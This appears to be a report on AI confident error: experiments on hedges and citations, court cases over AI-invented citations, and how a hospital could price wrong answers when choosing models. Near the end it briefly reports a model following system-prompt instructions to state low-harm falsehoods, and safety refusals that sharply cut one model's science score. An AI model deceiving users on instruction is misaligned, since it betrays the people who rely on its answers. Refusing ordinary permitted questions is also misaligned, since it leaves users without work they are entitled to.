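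In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately. The improvement apparently came from following fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Developers therefore can't assume that two phrases that seem to express the same doubt will affect readers equally.

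A hedge probably helps more when the reader can check the answer. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure of the first digit" can look at the scan, while someone who has to answer a physics question without looking it up can only guess. The doctor's expertise might also help her reject a wrong dose, but these experiments tested members of the public on text, so they cannot show how much a hedge would help a doctor.

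### Trust in citations that few people check

A citation also gives readers something to check, but it can raise their trust even if they never check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate how far they trusted each answer. GPT-4 wrote the answers, each at most three sentences long. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were either relevant web pages or random ones taken from the results for other participants' questions.

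People gave higher ratings to answers with citations, even when the citations were random, although they trusted answers with relevant citations more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked any.

Even the 10% may overstate how many sources people read, because Ding and colleagues measured checking by mouse movements, and participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, without opening the page. On the other hand, participants had little reason to check, since nothing depended on the answers. They trusted an answer less when they checked its citations. The researchers took this as support for the theory that checking is a sign of distrust, but seeing an irrelevant address could also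 have lowered a participant's trust.

People who check a random tenth of answers will miss nine out of ten bad citations. Checking only suspicious answers should work better, but readers are not good at identifying them. This is a problem for research agents, whose links usually work and lead to relevant pages even when those pages do not support the claim.

Reading the evidence does not always correct a reader's confidence either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either without help or with a model's explanations, retrieved passages, or both. Without help, they were guessing, and their confidence was appropriately low. With help, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgments were wrong. They were more confident with retrieved passages than with explanations, whether their judgments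 were right or wrong.

### What court filings show about checking

Lawyers have much stronger reasons to check. A court can fine them for citing a case that does not exist, and the other side's lawyers will probably look it up. The largest public record of such failures is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin maintains the database himself and invites readers to send him cases.

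The database held 2,184 decisions from dozens of countries on 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Decisions involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Not every decision included a penalty, and only 116 of the 587 involving lawyers led to a professional sanction.

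The list may now be growing at a steady, high rate. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026, an increase of about five a day. It grew at roughly the same pace from May to October. Some additions are older decisions that came to light later, so these figures are a better measure of the list's growth than of how often courts issue such decisions.

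Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and classified 53% as citations to cases that do not exist, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. The true share of misrepresentations and false quotations is probably larger, because looking up the name of a case exposes only invented cases.

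In one of the most severe cases, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered default judgment in February 2026 against a company in New York because of its lawyer's conduct. The company lost without a decision on the merits. The lawyer had filed a brief in June 2025, and within two days a lawyer for another defendant sent him a list of at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words he had quoted. When the judge later remarked that a quarter of his cases were invented, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

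He told the court that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, two of them with the legal tools vLex and Paxton AI. He had not checked the citations himself. He could have used a legal database at a bar association library but said he did not have time. Failla did not believe much of his account, including his suggestion that the automated checks had introduced the errors. She wrote that even if all of it were true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he had not read. The court could not establish what each tool did, so the case is weak evidence about how often such tools miss a false citation. But it shows how a person can treat an automated review as a reason not to read the source.

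Judge Failla entered default judgment over more than the invented cases in the lawyer's first brief. When she ordered him to explain them, he attributed a quotation to a real decision that did not contain it. The words came from an article on a law firm's website. He then submitted another brief with a case that did not exist, although earlier filings, including his own, had cited the right one. Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and was likely to do it again. She did not object to the use of AI itself.

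The problem extends beyond one unusual lawyer and beyond obvious use of a chatbot. A senior prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The reference reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. People who use a search engine may not notice that they are reading a model's text, let alone consider how confident the model is.

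Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages from a law and relied on statements by people who did not exist. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI but called the errors clerical. In October 2026, an appeals court sent the case to another judge.

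### What court filings cannot show

These cases show that professionals sometimes fail to check sources even when a false one can end a case or damage a career. They don't show how often models invent cases or how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without any error coming to light. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed British incidents. People without a professional lawyer account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, but Lee warns that this does not establish which group makes errors more often.

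Suppose American lawyers had submitted 1 million AI-assisted filings in 2026, that 1% contained a false citation, and that 3.6% of those false filings reached the database. That would produce 360 entries, close to the actual number. But 100,000 filings would also produce 360 entries if 4% contained a false citation and 9% of those reached the database, so the error rate can't be calculated from the number of entries alone. The audits of scientific papers avoid this problem because they searched a known number of papers or references for errors.

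Court decisions also rarely record what the reader saw. Vaquill found that most entries for American lawyers do not identify the AI tool, and the database has no field for the model's confidence, so we can't tell from these cases whether a lawyer would have checked a citation that the tool had marked as doubtful. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* kept submitting false citations after direct warnings from a judge, which suggests that a label reading "60% confidence" might not have stopped him either. His conduct was extreme, though, and most people who cite an invented case may never have suspected that it was false.

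### Should a system display its confidence?

A displayed confidence can help a busy reader decide what to check. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, there were 30 errors among the 600 claims stated at 99% and 160 among the 400 stated at 60%. If a team of doctors has time to check 400 claims and picks them at random, it will find about 76 of the 190 errors. If it checks the 400 claims stated at 60%, it will find 160, more than twice as many.

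Relying on the same numbers can also do harm. Suppose the team used to check all 1,000 claims and now skips those marked 99%. It saves 600 checks but misses 30 errors, and if those include the doses, the saving may not be worth it. To guard against this, the team could reserve some checks for claims marked 99%. If it checked 350 of the doubtful claims and 50 of those marked 99%, it would find about 18 fewer errors than if it spent all 400 checks on doubtful claims, but over time it would learn whether claims marked 99% are right 99% of the time.

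The experiments give some support to both views. Readers paid attention to verbal hedges, and hedges that matched the model's internal confidence improved their estimates. But readers also trusted answers more when they were longer or had random citations, neither of which made an answer more likely to be right. A precise percentage might impress them in the same way, even if the model had little basis for it. The hedging experiments used words, so they do not show how readers would respond to a percentage. They also did not test whether a warning on three of an answer's twenty claims leads readers to assume the other seventeen are safe.

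A hospital could test whether its doctors use a model's confidence by giving them a set of answers with known errors, including misread scans and unsupported citations, and showing the confidence to only half of the doctors. It should count how many errors each group catches, how many correct claims each group rejects and how often each group opens the scan or the source. It should count errors stated with high confidence separately, because showing the confidence could make doctors more likely to miss them. Asking the doctors how much they trust the system would be a poor substitute, because people in the experiment by Ding and colleagues reported more trust when the citations had nothing to do with the answer.

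## How should confident error count when a model is chosen?

The best model for a job depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In a factual test from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but almost five times as many wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Published scores can only narrow the choice, because a buyer's documents, scans and software also affect the error rate. To show that a system's error rate is below 1%, a buyer needs to check about 300 independent claims and find no errors. The main EU and US texts call for accuracy figures or for models that acknowledge uncertainty, but none of them legally requires calibrated confidence.

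### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Suppose the hospital wants to buy a system that answers questions like the doctor's. It could choose one in five steps:

1. List the types of claim the work requires, such as readings from a scan, doses, references, and statements about what a source found.
2. For each type, estimate what a right answer gains, what a wrong one costs and what an abstention costs, all in the same unit.
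3. Work out the confidence threshold from those prices.
4. Run each candidate system on claims from the hospital's own files that experts have already labelled.
5. For each type, compare how many claims each system can answer without exceeding the permitted share of errors.

The threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues sets the cost of abstaining at zero. In a hospital, it costs at least the time the doctor spends reading that the system has no answer. If a right answer gains b, a wrong one costs w and an abstention costs a, the system should answer when

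p > (w − a) ÷ (w + b)

The table applies this to four types of claim. Its values are invented and given in minutes of staff time, with harm to patients converted into the same unit.

| Claim | Right answer saves | Abstention costs | Wrong answer costs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and title of a background article | 5 | 1 | 20 | 76% |
| Whether a trial supports a treatment | 15 | 1 | 1,500 | 98.9% |
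| Kidney function, read from a scan | 2 | 1 | 600 | 99.5% |
| Recommended dose | 5 | 1 | 5,000 | 99.9% |

The penalty the hospital sets for a wrong dose is partly a guess, and it determines how much error the hospital can accept. At 500 minutes, the hospital could accept a 1.2% chance of error. At 5,000 minutes the limit is 0.12%, and at 50,000 it is 0.012%. If the pharmacists and the lawyers disagree by a factor of ten, the hospital can try both figures and see whether the same system ranks first.

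A later check reduces the average harm from an error. If a pharmacist catches nine out of ten wrong doses before they reach a patient, the average loss per error falls from 5,000 minutes to about 500, and the threshold falls to 98.8%. The hospital would have to measure that catch rate with the system in use, because pharmacists may check less carefully once they trust it.

Abstaining can also do harm. In an emergency, a missing kidney result might mean losing 300 minutes instead of 1, which would lower the threshold for that reading from 99.5% to 50%. The same model could answer too readily for a clinic and abstain too often for an emergency department.

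The threshold applies to each claim, while risk is an average over all the claims a system states. Suppose a system states 900 claims that each have a 99.9% chance of being right and 100 that each have a 91% chance. It will make about 10 errors, so its risk is just under 1%. But about nine of those errors will come from the 100 weaker claims, all of which a 99% threshold would have withheld. The hospital should therefore look separately at the stated claims with the lowest confidence.

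Comparing coverage at a permitted risk can favor a less accurate system. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 1,000 readings, and one gets 90% right if it answers them all while the other gets 84%. The hospital ranks each system's readings by confidence and accepts them, most confident first, until 1% of the accepted readings are wrong. The more accurate system might reach that limit after 400 readings and the other after 550, so the less accurate system would leave 450 readings for staff instead of 600.

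The best model may differ between types of claim, so a hospital can use one model for scans and another for references. For tasks where knowledge is important, Jackson and colleagues also suggest choosing a model by the demands of the use case rather than by its general performance.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test of factual knowledge, shows how much the price of an error can matter. In the table that Artificial Analysis published for 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the share it got right and i the share it got wrong,

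c − i = 0.54 and i = 0.11 × (1 − c)

so Carbon was right on about 58.6% of the questions and wrong on about 4.6%. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, the scores per 100 questions are

Fable: 68 − 22k

Carbon: 58.6 − 4.6k

The two are equal when k is 9.4 ÷ 17.4, or 0.54, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Declining every question |
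|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 17 | 0 |
| 19 | 95% | −350 | −29 | 0 |

Fable leads when errors carry no penalty. At a 90% threshold, Carbon still earns points, while Fable does much worse than a system that never answers. Above about 93%, Carbon also does worse than such a system. A hospital with a 99.9% threshold for doses could not take doses from either model's memory without filtering or checking the answers.

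Rounding in the published figures means Carbon's score at a penalty of 9 could be anywhere from 15 to 20. Chance gives that score a 95% margin of about 7 points either way, because Artificial Analysis runs the 3,000 questions only once and the result depends on fewer than 150 wrong answers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the answers. If it marked 1% of Carbon's right answers as wrong, Carbon would score about 6 points too low. These errors are small compared with the gap of almost 150 points between Carbon and Fable, but they could easily change the order of two cautious models.

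Gemini 4 Argon might score higher than Carbon at this penalty. With its hallucination rate of 4%, it would need to answer more than about 39% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy could be as high as about 49%.

Choosing by hallucination rate alone would lead to a very different model. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis's ranking on the original version of the test. That model has about 1 billion parameters and probably declined most of the questions.

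Combined scores also include a penalty for errors, though a buyer may not notice it. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate. Carbon earns about 10.3 of these 15 points and Fable about 8.4. But a model that declined every question would earn 5 points, slightly more than one that answered everything and got 49% right.

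Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work from the same company, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. This is stricter than ordinary grading, but a brief with an invented case still scores the same as a brief the model never finished. For a lawyer, filing the brief with the invented case is far worse, because a court may impose sanctions.

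### What if the model knows the penalty?

The scores above hold only if a model would give the same answers whatever the penalty. If the test's prompt stated a penalty of 9, the models might abstain more often, and Fable could gain more from this because it has more wrong answers to withhold.

With I-CALM, the prompt that states the scores, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. If Fable did the same, its score at a penalty of 9 would rise from −130 to −16, still below Carbon's 17. To match Carbon's 17, Fable would have to withhold about 81% of its wrong answers and no more than 19% of its right ones, and the prompt might raise Carbon's score too.

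For a fair comparison, the hospital should therefore tell every candidate model the same penalty for wrong answers. Models often adjust only slightly to a stated penalty, so the hospital should also record a confidence for each answer and try several cut-offs. A model that seems to answer too readily by default may do well once software removes its low-confidence answers, provided its confidence is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

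The candidates also change quickly. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the original test with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. Carbon led the November table nine days before Google made it generally available on its enterprise platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Between 9 and 18 November, Google added Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon to the same platform. A hospital choosing at the end of that month would have had at least three newer models to test. It would also have had to check that it could buy the tested setting, since Fable's figures are for maximum reasoning effort and Carbon's are for high effort.

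### Testing the system the hospital will use

The doctor will use the model through the hospital's software, which prepares the scan, adds a prompt, may run a search, and may send the answer to a second model for checking. Each of these steps can change the error rate, so the hospital has to test them together.

Sometimes a model other than the one being tested writes the answer. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks went to Claude Opus 4.8 because a safety filter had flagged them. Most of these tasks were scientific questions, including some in AA-Omniscience. The published figures for Fable 5.1 also come from a setup with a fallback model.

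Counting refusals as failures can lower a model's score sharply in one field while barely changing its overall score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives results for Fable 5 on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback, Fable 5 had an accuracy of 93% and came second. When the testers counted its refusals as failures, its accuracy fell to 56% and it came 94th, so the fallback had correctly answered more than a third of the questions. Across all the testers' benchmarks, the same change lowered the score only from 75.1% to 74.9%. A hospital whose software lacked the fallback could get refusals on the questions it cares about.

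A safety refusal gives no evidence about what the model knows. Like an abstention, it leaves the doctor without an answer, but a clearer scan or a search tool will not fix it. The hospital should therefore count refusals separately from abstentions.

Image quality can also change before the model receives the scan. For GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, Artificial Analysis converts each page to an image at 150 dots per inch, but goes as low as 72 when a model or provider limits request size. A digit in 10-point type is about 7 points tall, or about 15 pixels at 150 dots per inch and 7 at 72. At 7 pixels, a smudged 3 is hard to tell from an 8. The hospital should therefore test its own faxes and phone photographs through the software it plans to use, and look at the images that reach the model.

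Models in GDP.pdf also receive text that other software extracted from every page, so a good score doesn't show that a model can read the image. HLE-Diamond is a set of expert-level questions, 272 of which include an image, and models are asked to give a confidence score with each answer. These confidence scores could be used to measure calibration on the image questions, but Artificial Analysis reports only accuracy.

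The system prompt needs testing as well. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 follows system prompt instructions to state falsehoods it considers low in harm more often than other recent Claude models do. A vendor's instruction to "always give a definite answer" could similarly turn abstentions into confident errors, and a test without that instruction would miss them.

The test should use two separate sets of files. One is a random sample of ordinary work, which the hospital can use to estimate the error rate. The other contains difficult cases, such as smudged digits, missing pages, another patient's X-ray, withdrawn guidelines, and real trials that do not support the claim. Mixing the two would make the error rate look too high. The hospital should record the result for each claim before and after any check, so that it knows whether the check is worth doing.

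### How many claims to test

If a system's errors are independent and occur at rate r, the chance that it makes no errors in n claims is (1 − r)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 claims, this is 4.9%. A hospital that finds no errors in 300 high-confidence claims can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. When no errors are found, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3 ÷ n, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims with no errors.

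Even a few errors make the required sample much larger. The table gives the approximate number of claims needed for 95% confidence.

| Errors found | To show a rate below 1% | To show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,800 |

The hospital has to set the number of claims in advance. If it keeps adding claims until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

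A good system can fail such a test, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 claims. A bad system can also pass by luck. If the hospital tests ten systems that each have an error rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one makes no errors. The hospital should therefore test the winner again on new claims.

Labelling enough claims takes a lot of expert time. If a system gives high confidence to 60% of its claims, the hospital must label 500 claims to get 300 high-confidence ones, and it needs a separate sample for each type of claim. If an expert takes five minutes per claim, labelling 3,000 claims takes 250 hours. The labels must also be more accurate than the system.

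### Claims from the same document

Errors often occur together. A model may misread every number on a blurred page, or every result in a table after it shifts down a row. Twenty claims from one scan therefore provide less evidence than 20 from different scans.

Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect. If each document supplies m claims and the correlation between errors in the same document is ρ, then

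effective sample = claims ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Suppose the hospital takes 20 claims from each of 15 documents and the correlation is 0.2. The 300 claims provide as much information as about 63 independent ones (300 ÷ 4.8), so finding no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 4.7%. If all the claims in a document were right or wrong together, the hospital would have 15 independent results and could rule out only error rates above 18%.

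The correlation is hard to estimate when there are few errors or none. Taking one claim from each of 300 documents avoids most of the problem, but not all of it, because reports from one laboratory share the same layout and printer. A hospital that receives reports from 40 laboratories should include as many of those laboratories as possible.

### Testing again after an update

A new version of a model can abstain more or less often than the previous one even when its main score hardly changes. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

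Suppose an update adds 3 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 questions. The net score, which subtracts 1 point per error, stays the same, but a score that subtracts 9 points per error falls by 24. An update that looks neutral on a public leaderboard could therefore make the model much worse for the hospital.

The hospital should therefore ask the vendor to keep the version fixed and to give notice before changing it. After any change to the model, prompt, search tool or scanner, the hospital should rerun the old test and examine the claims where the two versions differ. That comparison can expose a new problem with little work, but it can't replace a new sample, because the 300 claims without an error were evidence about the old system.

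### Who should do the work?

Some buyers would choose the most accurate model and have people check its output. Others would choose the model that abstains best, and others would keep the task with people. The right choice depends mostly on how long checking takes and how many errors it catches.

Out of 100 AA-Omniscience questions, Fable gets 68 right, gets 22 wrong and leaves 10 unanswered, while Carbon gets 59 right, gets 5 wrong and leaves 36 unanswered. The few partly correct answers are counted as unanswered. Suppose a member of staff takes 10 minutes to answer a question from scratch and is wrong 1% of the time. Staff answer any question the model leaves unanswered and any whose answer the check rejects. For simplicity, suppose also that the check never rejects a right answer.

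| Arrangement | Quick, reliable check (1 minute, catches 99%) | Slow, weak check (5 minutes, catches 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable, every answer checked | 408 minutes, 0.54 errors left | 660 minutes, 11.2 errors left |
| Carbon, every answer checked | 474 minutes, 0.46 errors left | 705 minutes, 2.9 errors left |
| Carbon, no checks | 360 minutes, 5.4 errors left | 360 minutes, 5.4 errors left |
| People only | 1,000 minutes, 1 error left | 1,000 minutes, 1 error left |

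With the quick, reliable check, the most accurate model is usually the best choice. Using Fable with checks takes 48 minutes more than using Carbon without them, and leaves almost five fewer errors. Carbon with checks leaves slightly fewer errors than Fable with checks, but this would be worthwhile only for a hospital willing to use about 14 hours of staff time to prevent one error. Looking up a reference in a good database is also a quick, reliable check, so a model that suggests many references and gets some wrong can still be useful.

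Carbon's caution helps much more when the check is slow and weak. Checking all of Fable's answers takes nearly twice as long as using Carbon's answers unchecked, and leaves twice as many errors. Judging whether a trial supports a treatment may be closer to this case, because the doctor has to read the trial and can easily miss a difference between the trial's patients and her own.

People are the better choice in this example if the check is weak and an error does more harm than losing about two and a half hours of staff time. This assumes that they are wrong only 1% of the time. If they were wrong 4% of the time, leaving the task to them would take 295 minutes more than using Carbon with the weak check and would prevent almost no additional errors. A hospital can't assume that people are the safer option, so it should test its staff on the same claims as the models.

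The case for checking an accurate model's output is weaker if people skip the checks, as they usually did in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. A hospital that relies on these checks should use software that withholds an answer until someone has opened the source or the scan. It should also plant a few known errors to measure how many the staff catch.

An abstaining model has drawbacks too. It tends to leave staff the harder questions, which may take longer than the 10 minutes assumed here. And the fewer errors it makes, the less reason staff have to look for them, so they may miss the ones that remain.

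Some tasks should stay with people because the hospital can't test a system well enough. For a rare disease, the hospital may never have 300 independent claims to test, let alone the 3,000 needed to show an error rate below 0.1%. Tasks should also stay with people when checking an answer takes as long as producing it, since the model then saves no time.

In many hospitals, the right model will differ by type of claim. An accurate model with database lookups could suggest references, and a cautious one could read printed results and pass doubtful scans to staff. A doctor or pharmacist would continue to handle doses until a system had passed a test large enough to show that it met the threshold for doses.

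### What current rules ask for

Rules could save buyers some of this work by requiring vendors to publish error rates and calibration. So far they ask for less.

The EU AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* text. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy that users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it, which might include poor scans for the doctor's system.

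Article 15 does not mention calibration or abstention, and it does not specify which metrics are relevant. A provider might declare an accuracy of 68% without stating whether the other 32% were abstentions or false statements. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory text, calls for clear information without misleading statements, and a regulator could use it against such an omission. Article 15 also directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so later standards could include calibration.

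Buyers cannot rely on these duties yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 will apply, after a postponement, from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Annex III includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, so a hospital may have to wait until August 2028. A general chatbot that a doctor uses on her own initiative may not be a high-risk system.

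Under the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), federal agencies must put two principles into their contracts for language models. One concerns ideological neutrality. The other, truth-seeking, requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The memorandum covers a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a private one, and it exempts national security systems.

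Agencies must request four things from the vendor in every solicitation: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for more, including measures that affect factual accuracy, instructions for handling incomplete information, accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and features that make the model cite its sources. The memorandum tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

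However, Vought's memorandum sets no measure of calibration and no maximum error rate. A model that added "I may be wrong" to every answer could pass as acknowledging uncertainty, though the phrase would not help anyone find the errors. The required documents may not help either, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the nine technical reports and model cards they examined. An agency that wants such figures has to ask for them. The memorandum also suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features, which would help them decide when to test again. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office's director extends it.

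In its 2024 Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the word "confabulation" for false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. The profile suggests that organizations verify a system's sources and citations before deployment and during use. The profile is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to measure calibration.

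In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI in medical devices, which recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients. A confidence interval shows how precisely a study measured a device's accuracy. A hospital would still have to ask separately for evidence that the device's confidence in each patient's result is calibrated. The guidance is not binding, and a general-purpose model falls under device law only if a company intends its product for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment.
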